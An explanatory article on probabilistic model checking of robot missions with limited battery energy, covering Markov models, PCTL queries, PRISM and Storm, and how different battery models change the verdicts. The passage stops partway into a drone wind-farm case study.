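# Probabilistic model checking of robot missions with limited energy, and how modelling choices change the verdicts

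## What does a probabilistic model checker compute about a robot's mission?

Probabilistic model checking is a method for computing how likely a system is to meet its requirements. An engineer describes the system in a mathematical model, which lists the random events that may occur and their probabilities, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the requirement holds, taking account of every way the model can behave. The first algorithms date from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove the correctness of programs that make random choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys uses of the method since then, from network protocols and pacemakers to satellites and robots.

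For a robot, the requirement usually concerns completing a mission, such as inspecting turbines, patrolling rooms or collecting data from sensors, and coming back. Wind, currents and detours make energy consumption vary between trips, and a robot with an empty battery may never return. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Parker, 2019) describes a DARPA-funded project on autonomous underwater vehicles that aimed to avoid losing the vehicle through excessive power consumption. The checker used models of battery use, component failures, and the ocean and its tides.

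The checker returns a verdict, which is either a number, such as a success probability of 0.97, or a pass or fail against a required bound. The verdict is exact for the model, up to a small numerical error. How useful it is for the robot depends on what went into the model, so it helps to see a model built from scratch.

### States, transitions and open choices

A state gives the value of every variable in the model, for example "at the third waypoint, battery at 60%, radiation normal". A transition is a step from one state to another. In a discrete-time Markov chain, every transition has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state, and the probabilities of the transitions leaving a state add to 1.

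The chain therefore has no memory. It makes no difference to the next step whether the robot reached the third waypoint quickly or after a long struggle against the wind. If some part of the past does matter for the future, the modeller has to make it part of the state. (This is why the energy left in the battery has to appear there in some form.)

A discrete-time chain moves in steps, and a step need not represent any particular length of time. When timing matters, modellers often use a continuous-time Markov chain, which has rates instead of probabilities and an exponentially distributed wait before each event. If a motor fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, its mean time to failure is 100 hours, and the probability that it fails during a two-hour flight is $1 - e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.0198. When several events are possible, the probability that a given one happens first is its rate divided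 by the sum of all their rates. If a sensor on the same robot fails at 0.03 per hour, the motor fails before the sensor with probability 0.01/0.04, or 0.25.

Some uncertainties have no probability attached. The robot's controller may be free to take either of two routes, or the modeller may have no idea how often an operator will interrupt. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with open choices like these, which the literature calls nondeterminism. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for what happens next, but the model does not specify how likely each action is. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice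 per state.

### A three-leg mission, worked by hand

Suppose a robot flies a mission with three legs. Each leg uses 1 unit of energy with probability 0.8 and 2 units with probability 0.2, independently of the other legs. The battery starts with 4 units, and the mission fails if a leg needs more energy than the battery has left. A probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the robot finishes the mission.

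Each state between legs records how many legs remain and how many units of energy are left, so the mission starts at (3, 4). A first leg that uses one unit leads to (2, 3), and one that uses two units leads to (2, 2). Following every possibility this way produces nine states, including a single state for failure.

| State (legs left, units left) | After a cheap leg (0.8) | After an expensive leg (0.2) | Probability of finishing |
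|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, 0) | finished | finished | 1 |
| Failed | – | – | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Failed | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.96 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.64 |
| (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | 0.896 |

The last column comes from one equation, applied from the end of the mission back to its beginning. Let $p(n,e)$ be the probability of finishing with $n$ legs to go and $e$ units left. Then

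$$p(n,e) = 0.8\,p(n-1,\,e-1) + 0.2\,p(n-1,\,e-2),$$

where $p(0,e)=1$ for any $e$ of zero or more, and $p$ is 0 as soon as the energy would turn negative. With one leg left and one unit in the battery, only a cheap leg will do, so the value is 0.8. With two legs and three units, the value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. With two legs and two units, both legs have to be cheap: $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. At the start, then,

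$$p(3,4) = 0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.896.$$

Three legs cost at least 3 units, so a budget of 4 allows at most one expensive leg. The probability of no expensive leg is 0.512 and of exactly one is 0.384, which add up to 0.896, matching the earlier result. With a budget of 5, the mission fails only if all three legs are expensive, which has probability 0.008, so the success probability rises to 0.992.

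A model checker does essentially this, with more states. But real missions contain loops. For example, a robot that fails to dock may try again from the same state, so that state's value appears on both sides of its own equation. The checker then can't simply work backwards and has to solve the equations together, usually by starting from rough values and improving them until they barely change.

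### Writing down the requirement

The formal language for requirements is a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens along a run of the model. The most important one here is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which dates from the 1990s. Its central operator is P, for probability, and its simplest operator is F, meaning "eventually" (or "in the future").

For the three-leg mission, the bounded query `P>=0.95 [ F "done" ]` is true if the probability that the robot eventually finishes is at least 0.95, and false otherwise. The numerical query `P=? [ F "done" ]` returns the probability itself. Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that this number is enough to answer every bounded query about the same event. With a probability of 0.896, a requirement of at least 0.85 holds and one of at least 0.9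 fails.

| Query | With 4 units | With 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| `P>=0.95 [ F "done" ]` | false | true |
| `P=? [ F "done" ]` | 0.896 | 0.992 |
| `P=? [ F ("done" & energy>=1) ]` | 0.512 | 0.896 |

The third query gives the probability that the robot finishes with at least one unit of energy left, a slightly stricter criterion for success. With 4 units, the robot meets it barely half the time.

The operator U, for "until", expresses conditions that have to hold along the way. For example, `P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]` requires the robot to reach its goal without colliding first, with probability at least 0.99 (`!` means "not"). Both F and U can take a step limit, so `F<=10` means "within ten steps".

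To answer questions about amounts of energy, modellers attach rewards to the model. A reward is a number that adds up along a run, such as minutes flown or units of energy used. Despite the name, in robotics it more often measures something to be minimised. A query with the operator R returns the reward's expected value, which is the average over all runs weighted by their probabilities. Each leg of the example uses $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ units on average, so a robot with a battery large enough never to fail (6 units would do) uses an average of 3.6 units per mission. About one mission in ten needs more than 4 units, but an engineer who saw only the average might think a budget of 4 comfortable.

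### PRISM, Storm and a command read aloud

PRISM, which began as a university project in Birmingham and now has its home in Oxford, is the tool behind most of the robot studies that follow. It is free and open source, and PRISM reached version 4.11 in October 2026. A model in its language consists of one or more modules. Each module has variables, whose values together make up its state, and commands, which describe how those values change. Here is the main command for the three-leg mission:

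```
[] legs>0 & energy>=2 -> 0.8:(legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-1)
                       + 0.2:(legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-2);
```

This command means that if at least one leg remains and the battery holds at least two units, the number of remaining legs falls by one and the battery loses one unit with probability 0.8 or two units with probability 0.2. The condition before the arrow is the guard, and the command applies only in states where the guard is true. The prime mark on `legs'` denotes the value after the step. Two more commands, with guards for a battery at 1 and at 0, send the robot to failure when it doesn't have enough energy for its leg. Modellers can put a name in the square brackets to make two modules take a step together. A module can read another module's variables but can change only its own.

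Published robot models look similar but are longer. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a ground robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store. One module handles navigation, the battery and radiation readings. The other is a safety wrapper that slows or stops the robot when radiation rises. The battery starts at 100 and loses 20 per move at full speed or 10 at reduced speed. Every move carries a 0.01 risk of straying into a forbidden zone, and a command ends the mission if the charge falls below 30 before the last waypoint. The paper's properties include all the types above: the probability that the mission eventually succeeds, the probability that it succeeds within five steps, the expected number of moves before it ends, and queries about the wrapper with a probability bound of exactly 1 or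 0.

The other main tool is Storm. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that it accepts models in PRISM's language and several others, including the fault trees and Petri nets that reliability engineers use. An engineer can therefore write a model once and run it in both programs. Both tools expand the short description into an explicit list of states and transitions, then set up and solve the equations. They can afterwards produce extra information, such as the best policy.

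### Why not simply simulate?

The success rate can also be estimated by simulating the mission many times with random energy use on each leg and counting the successes. Simulation is easy to set up and can handle very large models, but its estimates have sampling error. A thousand simulated three-leg missions would typically give a success rate between about 0.877 and 0.915, which is too wide a range to show whether the mission meets a requirement of 0.9. Telling 0.896 from 0.9 with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 22,000 runs. The backward equations give 0.896 without sampling error in six lines of arithmetic.

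Rare failures widen the gap. If a mission fails once in a million flights, a hundred thousand simulated flights will most likely contain no failure. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a comparison of software in the field, explains that either the number of runs needed becomes impractical or the estimate becomes imprecise or even incorrect. Specialists have developed better sampling methods for such cases, but an exhaustive calculation doesn't need them, because a transition with probability 0.000001 takes no more effort than one with probability 0.5.

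Open choices also make simulation harder. To generate a run, the simulator has to pick an action at each choice, and the model doesn't specify how to pick it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that simulation-based checking works particularly well for Markov chains, which have no open choices, and for questions about a limited period of time.

### The price of checking everything

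A weakness of exhaustive checking is the number of states, which multiplies with each new variable. In the nuclear robot's model, location can take 7 values, the battery 101, radiation 3, the safety mode 3, the speed 3, and a record of whether an operator has intervened 2. That makes 38,178 combinations for a robot with four waypoints. Most of them can never occur, partly because the battery level only changes in tens, and the tool builds only those that can. But if two such robots share one model, each state of the first can be paired with each state of the second, which gives almost 1.5 billion combinations.

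This is called state-space explosion. Volk and colleagues illustrate it with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A small version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has around 22,500.

One remedy is to store the transitions in a compressed form that exploits regularities in the model. In the board game, this replaces a list of 44,954 transitions with a diagram of 946 nodes. Another is to merge states that behave alike, which shrinks the same model by 95%. Researchers have used compressed storage to check models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than $10^{10}$ states. Compression works better the more regular the model is, so it probably helps less with a robot in a building full of people than with a network protocol that repeats the same exchange.

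The remaining remedy is to simplify the model by including fewer battery levels, fewer kinds of weather, or only one robot at a time. Everyone does this to some extent. Unlike compression or merging, it produces a different model, so the verdict applies to the simplified model rather than the original.

### Checking a controller and finding one

An engineer can use a model checker to find out how well a finished controller performs, which is called verification, or to find a good controller when none exists yet, which is called synthesis. A small example from PRISM's *Robot navigation* tutorial shows how the two tasks differ.

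A robot starts in one corner of a grid of six squares and must reach a goal square. If it heads east, it moves to a hazardous square with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. If it heads south, it reaches a square next to the goal with probability 0.4, the hazardous square with probability 0.1, and a dead end with probability 0.5. From the square next to the goal, one more move is certain to reach the goal. From the hazardous square, the best move leads to the square next to the goal half the time and to another dead end the other half.

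Verification evaluates an existing controller. Suppose it heads south first, then makes the best move from wherever it lands. Fixing those decisions turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the probability of reaching the goal is $0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Synthesis searches all policies for the best one, which here is to keep heading east until the robot moves. The robot is then certain to reach the hazardous square eventually and has an even chance of reaching the goal from there, so the probability is 0.5.

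The answer depends on the requirement. If the robot must reach the goal without entering the hazardous square, heading east is useless. The best policy is to go south, which succeeds with probability 0.4.

A stricter form of verification fixes no controller and requires the property to hold whatever choices are made. The grid robot fails a bound of 0.45 in this sense because one possible policy steers it into a dead end every time, even though synthesis finds another policy that meets the bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines both problems. Verification requires the bound to hold for all strategies, while synthesis looks for at least one strategy that meets it. Which problem is relevant depends on who or what makes the choices. The robot chooses its own route, so the best case is relevant there. If the open choice is how the weather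 or a stranger in the corridor behaves, a cautious engineer will want the worst case.

Verifying fixed controllers has become more pressing as neural networks are increasingly used for them, because engineers can learn little about what a network will do by reading its weights. Gross had language models write the weights of small control networks directly, and used Storm to compute how often the resulting networks met their requirements. In one run, a round of corrections brought the network into agreement with the optimal action in 98.4% of the test states but made it violate a fuel reserve requirement, evidently because of errors in the few remaining states. The model checker detected this because, unlike an agreement score, it follows the consequences of each action through the whole mission.

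In a 2025 survey of roughly 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found a clear trend towards synthesis across the field, especially apparent in robotics and autonomous systems. One long-running project put mobile robots into offices and care homes, with model checking inside the control software to recompute policies as the robots' maps changed. In another project, underwater vehicles collected data from sensors by following policies that a planner produced using probabilistic model checking. These policies did better than hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples: mission controllers for drones, the handover of objects between robots and people, and robots whose perception relies on machine learning.

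### What kind of fact a verdict is

The checker's result is a mathematical fact about the model. For the three-leg mission, the figure of 0.896 follows from the number of legs, the budget of 4 units, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the assumption that the legs are independent. If a quarter of real missions failed over a whole season, that would be good evidence that these premises describe the robot badly, but the calculation would still be correct.

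The checker also does not test whether 0.8 was the right number. If a second team, with data from calmer days, puts the probability of a low-energy leg at 0.9, the same equations give 0.972. A mission with 4 units that failed the 0.95 requirement now passes it, although both teams' calculations are correct.

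## How is a robot's limited energy represented in the model?

In the three-leg mission, the battery level is a whole number in the state, and each leg lowers it by 1 or 2. Published models represent energy in several other ways, some simpler and some closer to the physics of a battery. The choice affects how many states the model has, which properties the checker can evaluate, and whether the robot can run out of energy in it.

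### Energy as a running total

The simplest method is to represent energy as a reward, which adds no states to the model. But the running total can't affect the robot's behaviour, because a command's guard can refer to the model's variables but not its rewards. A robot modelled this way can't turn back when its battery runs low and doesn't stop when it's empty.

If the three-leg mission has no energy variable and each leg instead adds 1 or 2 units to a reward, the query `P=? [ F "done" ]` returns 1, whatever battery the real robot carries. The expected energy is still 3.6 units. A checker that supports limits on rewards can also compute the probability that the total stays within 4 units, which is 0.896 as before, but it must track the total along each run, much as if the total were in the state.

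*Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards to represent the energy used by an underwater vehicle that searches for a pipeline on the seabed and then inspects it. The vehicle can search from three altitudes. From higher up it sees more of the seabed and is less likely to get seaweed in its thrusters, but it can only search from there in clear water. Each step of the model represents one minute. The vehicle uses 1 unit of energy in an ordinary minute and 2 in a minute spent recovering from a thruster failure. Changing between the lowest and highest altitudes uses 4 units, and any other change of altitude uses 2. When the water is clear enough for more than one altitude, the model leaves the choice open, so the results are minima and maxima over all policies.

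| | North Sea, 10 m of pipeline | Caribbean, 30 m of pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability of finishing | 1 | 1 |
| Expected energy (units) | 24.78 to 44.39 | 59.08 to 4,723.29 |
| Expected time (minutes) | 23.66 to 32.40 | 55.54 to 1,315.58 |

The worst policy in the Caribbean uses an average of 4,723 units of energy to inspect 30 metres of pipeline, and the mission still succeeds with probability 1, although a real vehicle would presumably run out of battery long before the end. The longest expected time is about 22 hours, so this policy must use at least 3.6 units per minute on average. That is close to the 4 units used to move between the lowest and highest altitudes, so the vehicle apparently spends most of the mission going up and down. Murky water would prevent this by forcing it to stay low.

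Päßler and colleagues intend the expected energy as a guide to how much charge the vehicle needs before deployment, though an average may not be the right number to compare with a battery's capacity. The unsafe states in their model represent thruster failures. The minimum probability of avoiding these states throughout the mission is 0.65 in the North Sea and 0.32 in the Caribbean. The model would need a variable for the charge to treat a flat battery as another unsafe state.

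### Energy as a level in the state

When the battery charge is part of the model's state, guards can depend on it, so the robot can turn back at a certain level and the mission can end when the battery is empty. However, the checker then has to distinguish every combination of charge and the rest of the state.

RoboStar's *Internal Mail Delivery Robot*, a worked example adapted from a PRISM tutorial, represents energy as units of battery charge. The robot moves at random between nine locations in a building, collecting and delivering mail. Every move away from the charging station uses one unit, and the robot regains four units per step while at the station. If the battery runs out anywhere else, the robot enters a state called "Stuck" and stays there.

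| Battery capacity | States | Expected moves before the battery is empty | Time to compute (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 225,784 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 374,244 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 509,108 | 25.8 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 643,972 | 31.7 | 24.0 |

The robot's choice of where to go does not depend on its remaining charge, so it is certain to get stuck eventually, and the useful question is how long that takes. The checker calculates the expected number of moves as a reward accumulated until the charge reaches zero. From 12 units upwards, each extra unit of charge adds exactly 33,716 states to the model and about one and a half moves to the expected total. Energy levels and rewards therefore work well together, since the level determines when the run ends and the reward measures what happened before that.

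An earlier version of the same model has 25,935,984 states at a capacity of 20, forty times as many as the later version, and takes almost eight minutes for the same query. The extra states come from the way the modules take steps together. Both versions give 31.69 moves, but the expected number of deliveries before the battery runs out is 1.17 in the earlier version and 0.61 in the later one. The very first version gives 0.52. Since the number of moves hardly differs, the cause is presumably the coordination between movement and mail handling, not the battery. Even so, two models with nearly the same energy results can differ by a factor of two in how much work the robot does with that energy.

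### Rounding

An energy level has to be a whole number of some unit, so the modeller has to round both the battery's capacity and the energy each action uses. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) analyses a drone that inspects 36 wind turbines, with charge counted in tenths of an ampere-hour (Ah). The drone's battery stores 180 watt-hours and lasts half an hour in light wind, so a 15-minute inspection uses half the energy, or 90 watt-hours. At the battery's normal 22 volts, this is 90/22 = 4.09 Ah. The study's table gives 4.0 Ah, although rounding to one decimal place would give 4.1.

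An error of 0.09 Ah per inspection is small relative to the 11 Ah battery, but it would add up to 3.3 Ah if all 36 inspections took place at 22 volts. That is most of the charge needed for another inspection. The error can reverse the outcome of a run that barely stays within a limit, but it does not affect the outcome of a run that ends with plenty of charge.

The three-leg mission shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a low-energy leg actually uses 1.3 units, while a high-energy leg still uses 2 and the battery still holds 4. Three low-energy legs need 3.9 units, which the battery can just supply. Any mission with a high-energy leg needs at least 4.6 units and fails. The true probability of success is therefore 0.512, the probability of three low-energy legs.

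| Smallest unit in the model | Cost of a cheap leg in the model | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.512 |
| 1, rounded to the nearest | 1 | 0.896 |
| 1, rounded up | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, rounded up | 1.5 | 0 |

Rounding energy use up and battery capacity down gives a result that is never too optimistic, at least for a robot that doesn't base its decisions on its charge. Rounding the other way gives an upper limit. With whole units, the two calculations establish only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.896. Smaller units narrow this range but require more charge levels. A 4-unit battery has 41 levels when measured in tenths, instead of 5 in whole units.

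### A fixed tank and a constant drain

Most published models with a battery level add two more simplifications: an action always costs the same amount, and a recharge always restores the same full capacity. The battery then behaves like a fuel tank. Zhao and colleagues found these assumptions in earlier studies of both drones and robot swarms. (The robots in the swarms regained energy by finding "food".)

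The nuclear inspection robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues is built this way, so we can check its battery's behaviour by hand. The battery starts at 100 and each full-speed move uses 20, so three moves leave 40, which is above the abort limit of 30. The model tests the charge before each move, so the robot can make its fourth and last move and complete the mission with 20 left. Slow moves use only 10 each. The charge therefore never falls below 40 while the mission is unfinished, and the abort command can never run. The battery adds a variable with 101 possible values to the model's state but has no effect on the probability of success.

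The same successful run takes the charge below the limit of 30 on its last move. One of the paper's properties is the probability that this ever happens, and it happens in every run with four full-speed moves. So a run can count as a success under one property and as a battery risk under another.

Without changing the energy figures, a modeller could just as reasonably have made the guard test the charge that would remain after the move instead of the charge before it. A robot with a charge of 40 would then have to abort instead of making its fourth full-speed move. It could finish only if a radiation warning had already slowed it down, because a slow move from 40 leaves exactly 30. Each move has a probability of about 0.08 of leading to a warning, and the warning would have to come during the first three moves, so fewer than a quarter of missions could succeed.

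A model with constant drain can still include uncertainty. In the three-leg mission, each of the two kinds of leg has a constant drain, and the choice between them is random. The tank model leaves out the effects of the battery's own condition, such as the voltage drop during a flight or capacity fade over successive recharges. Zhao and colleagues criticise the constant-drain assumption but consider it preferable when the battery holds far more than the mission needs. That seems right for a single short trip with a good margin, but the assumption is harder to justify for a robot that recharges dozens of times and flies close to its limit on each trip.

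### Flight time instead of energy

If a drone always draws the same power, the energy it uses is proportional to its flight time. The wind-farm drone's 180 watt-hours last 30 minutes at 360 watts, so a modeller could replace the battery in the model with a time limit. This is convenient because flight time is easier to measure than energy, and the calculation no longer includes voltage.

*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) uses flight time in place of energy for a drone that works with a ground vehicle. The vehicle carries the drone to a release point, meets it again after the drone has toured several places, and recharges it on the way to the next release point. The drone may fly for at most 600 seconds per tour. PRO-SPECT is a planning algorithm, not a model checker, but it addresses a similar question: it looks for a plan that keeps the probability of exceeding the limit, over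 the whole mission, below a bound chosen by the user.

For each tour, the planner adds up the means and the variances of the travel times and treats the total as if it followed a normal distribution. If the total has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of staying within the limit is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{600-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a tour consists of six stretches of 900 metres, each with a mean time of 90 seconds and a standard deviation of 9 seconds. The tour's mean is 540 seconds, and its standard deviation is $9\sqrt{6}$, or about 22 seconds. The drone lands in time with probability 0.997. Over ten such tours the probability is about 0.968, which would satisfy a user who accepts a 5% risk of failure but not one who accepts 1%. (The planner also includes the risk that the ground vehicle arrives late, which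 this example leaves out.)

Fowler and colleagues tested the planner on random missions with 25 to 100 places to visit in an area 4 kilometres square, and simulated each plan 1,000 times. When the user allowed a 10% risk of failure, between 0.6% and 1.8% of missions failed, depending on the number of places. When the user allowed 50%, between 3% and 11% failed. The plans are safer than requested, probably in part because the planner adds tours until the bound holds and then uses the safest plan it can find with that many tours. An older planner with a fixed safety margin failed on 90% of missions with 100 places and a nominal risk of 50%. Its margin applied to each tour separately, and the risks accumulated over the mission.

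Flight time can substitute for energy only while power stays nearly constant, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. In the wind-farm study's code, a 15-minute inspection in strong wind uses twice as much charge as one in light wind. A model that counts only minutes would deduct half of the drone's half-hour allowance for either inspection, even though the one in strong wind uses all the energy that the allowance represents.

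### Keeping the battery out of the state

For some questions, the model can include a battery without multiplying its states. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, add three things to an ordinary MDP: an energy cost for each action, a battery capacity, and a set of reload states where the robot can recharge. The battery level changes by a simple rule. If the robot has $r$ units and takes an action that costs $c$, its new level is

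$$r' = \begin{cases} r-c & \text{in an ordinary state,}\\ \mathit{cap}-c & \text{in a reload state,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathit{cap}$ is the capacity. A robot in a reload state thus starts its next action with a full battery. It fails if the level would fall below zero.

The algorithm never lists all combinations of state and battery level. For each state, it works out the lowest level from which the robot can be sure of reaching a charger. Let $m(s)$ be that level. Then

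$$m(s) = \min_a \Big( C(s,a) + \max_{t} m(t) \Big),$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$, the maximum covers all states $t$ that the action may lead to, and a reload state counts as 0. If the robot can't get from one reload state to another on a full battery, the algorithm crosses the first off the list of usable chargers and repeats the calculation.

The probabilities don't appear in this equation because the robot has to survive every possible outcome, whether its probability is 0.000001 or 0.9. In the three-leg mission, every leg may use 2 units, so a robot with no charger on the way needs 6 units to be safe. With a battery of 4 or 5 units, no safe policy exists, although the success probabilities are 0.896 and 0.992 respectively. If there were a charger after each leg, a battery of 2 units would be enough.

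The robot must also complete its task. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot with a battery capacity of 20 units uses 5 units each time it tries to reach its target. Each attempt works half the time. After a failure, the robot needs 3 units to return to where it can try again, or 5 to reach a charger. It should therefore try only when it has at least 10 units. It arrives from the charger with 19, so if the first attempt fails, it returns with 11 and can try again. If the second attempt fails, it returns with 3 and goes to recharge. The chance of failing both attempts is a quarter, so the chance of not having reached the target after five full batteries is 1 in 1,024. The robot can repeat this for as long as necessary, so it reaches the target with probability 1 and never runs out of energy.

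This method greatly reduces the number of states. The 2020 paper includes an electric car driving through Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, with energy costs based on real traffic data and reload states near real fast-charging stations. The model has 7,378 states, while an ordinary MDP that includes the battery level in its state has 527,475 at a capacity of 95. The 2021 paper compares its own program, FiMDP, with Storm on tasks for an underwater vehicle in uncertain currents. The largest task has a grid of 50 by 50 cells and a capacity of 500, which allows about 1.25 million combinations of cell and battery level. Storm was faster on small tasks, and FiMDP was faster on the rest.

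The algorithms handle only questions about certainty, and a policy that is certain to succeed may still take a very long time. In another test with the underwater vehicle, the basic algorithm produced a policy that reaches the target with probability 1. Blahoudek and colleagues simulated it 10,000 times, and the vehicle never reached the target within 200 steps. The algorithm takes only energy and certainty into account, so it does not favour quick routes. A modified version, which favours actions with a good chance of making progress, took 15 steps on average. Finding the fastest safe policy, or the probability of success when success cannot be guaranteed, is harder, and no comparably efficient algorithm was known in 2021.

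Consumption MDPs also assume that every recharge fills the battery and takes a single step. Energy models, another family, let any step add or remove any amount of energy, which would suit a robot with a solar panel. But even the simplest questions about energy models are as hard as a well-known open problem in game theory, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to answer them quickly.

If a robot charges for an hour between two jobs, the time at the charger matters as much as the energy. *Battery Charge Scheduling in Long-Life Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Tomy, Lacerda and colleagues, 2020) schedules charging with multi-objective model checking in PRISM, which handles several goals at once, such as completing tasks and keeping the battery charged. It can also calculate how much of one goal a policy has to give up for another.

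### Batteries that recover at rest

All of these models treat the battery as a single store in which any remaining charge is available immediately. Real batteries, however, show what engineers call the recovery effect. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a phone that shuts down with an empty battery and works again after lying idle for a while.

The kinetic battery model explains it with two connected wells. The first holds the available charge, $y_1$, which the robot can draw on directly. The second holds the bound charge, $y_2$, which can reach the robot only by flowing into the first. If the robot draws a current $I$, then

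$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = -I + k(h_2-h_1), \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = -k(h_2-h_1),$$

$$h_1 = \frac{y_1}{c}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{y_2}{1-c}.$$

Here $c$ is the share of the capacity in the first well, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the charge in the two wells. The constant $k$ determines how easily charge flows between them. In a full, rested battery the heights are equal and nothing flows. When the robot draws current, the height in the first well drops and charge starts to flow in from the second, but under a heavy load it flows in more slowly than the robot draws it out. The battery cuts out when the first well is empty, even if the second still holds charge. During a rest, charge flows into the first well until the heights are equal again.

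The amount of charge that is out of reach at any moment is $u = (1-c)(h_2-h_1)$, and the battery cuts out when the total remaining charge has fallen to $u$. The two equations combine into

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{1-c}{c}\,I - k'u, \qquad k' = \frac{k}{c(1-c)}.$$

A load makes $u$ grow, and at rest it decays towards zero.

For the three-leg mission, suppose that each well holds half the capacity and that $u$, the charge out of reach, halves during a rest as long as one leg. (These numbers are invented.) A leg that uses $I$ units then changes $u$ to $u/2 + 0.72\,I$. Suppose the battery starts with 4 units and each leg uses 1. After the first leg, 3 units remain and 0.72 are out of reach. After the second, 2 remain and 1.08 are out of reach. At the end of the third, only 1 unit would remain, with 1.26 out of reach, so the battery cuts out before the robot finishes the leg. If the robot rests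 for the length of one leg before the third, $u$ falls from 1.08 to 0.54. It then rises to 0.99 during the third leg, just below the 1 unit remaining, so the robot completes the mission.

The same arithmetic for every combination of cheap and expensive legs gives these probabilities of finishing:

| Battery capacity | Single store | Two wells, no rest | Two wells, one rest before the last leg |
|---|---|---|---|
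| 4 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

Without a rest, this battery behaves as if it were 2 units smaller. In the single-store model, resting makes no difference, because it neither uses energy nor adds any. A checker searching for the best policy in that model could therefore leave out the rest, even though a robot with 4 units has no chance without one.

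The timing of loads matters particularly for satellites, which typically charge their batteries in sunlight and drain them in the Earth's shadow on every orbit. Zhao and colleagues cite one analysis that models a satellite's battery with the kinetic model in a timed automaton, a kind of model with built-in clocks, and another that applies the kinetic model to wireless sensors. They also cite work on real and ideal batteries that focuses on the recovery effect and includes the control of a robot with limited energy.

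A model with discrete states has to track a separate charge level for each well. If charge is counted in tenths of a unit, a 4-unit battery has 41 possible levels as a single store, but 441 combinations of levels as two wells of 2 units each. Rounding can also remove the recovery effect from the model, because a flow between the wells of less than half the smallest increment per step rounds to zero. The modeller also has to measure $c$ and $k$ for the particular battery. The standard equations still leave out voltage drop and capacity fade, and the satellite analysis left capacity fade for future work.

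## What changed when a drone mission was checked with a more realistic battery?

Zhao and colleagues added voltage drop and capacity fade to a PRISM model of a drone that inspects an offshore wind farm. They then checked the same mission with simpler battery models, so their results show how much the battery model alone can change a verdict.

The mission is based on a real industry survey project. Energy companies are interested in resident drones, which stay at a site and repeat the same inspection with less manual labour. In the model, 36 turbines stand 500 metres apart in a six-by-six grid, with the drone's base at the centre. The drone flies at about 10 metres per second, spends 15 minutes on each turbine, and needs less than a minute to take off or land. A recharge takes 90 minutes. The 11 Ah battery is enough for one inspection and occasionally two, so the drone has to return to base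 dozens of times.

### Four modules

The model has one PRISM module each for the drone, the grid, the environment and the battery. The drone module tracks whether the drone is waiting at the base, airborne, at a turbine, finished with an inspection, back above the base, or landed. It also has two states that end the mission, one for when the drone has inspected all 36 turbines and one for when it runs out of battery.

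The grid module tracks the drone's position and the turbines still to inspect. The drone follows a fixed snake-shaped route through the 25 square cells between the turbines. Each turbine is assigned to the neighbouring cell nearest the base, so 16 cells have one turbine to inspect, eight have two, and the central cell has four. After a recharge, the drone resumes at the cell where it stopped inspecting.

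In the environment module, the wind is either low or high. Before each action, it switches with a fixed probability, 0.1 in the baseline case. The drone takes off only in low wind, but the wind may rise during the flight. The wind is the only source of randomness, and the route and all of the drone's decisions are fixed, so the model is an ordinary Markov chain.

The battery module records the charge, the voltage level and the number of recharges. The four modules together typically produce about 100,000 states and 170,000 transitions.

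### Falling voltage and fading capacity

Electrical power is voltage times current. A drone in steady wind needs constant power, but its battery's voltage falls as the charge runs down, so the current has to rise. The wind-farm drone needs 360 watts in low wind, so it draws 14.4 amperes at 25 volts, 16.4 at 22 volts and 18 at 20 volts.

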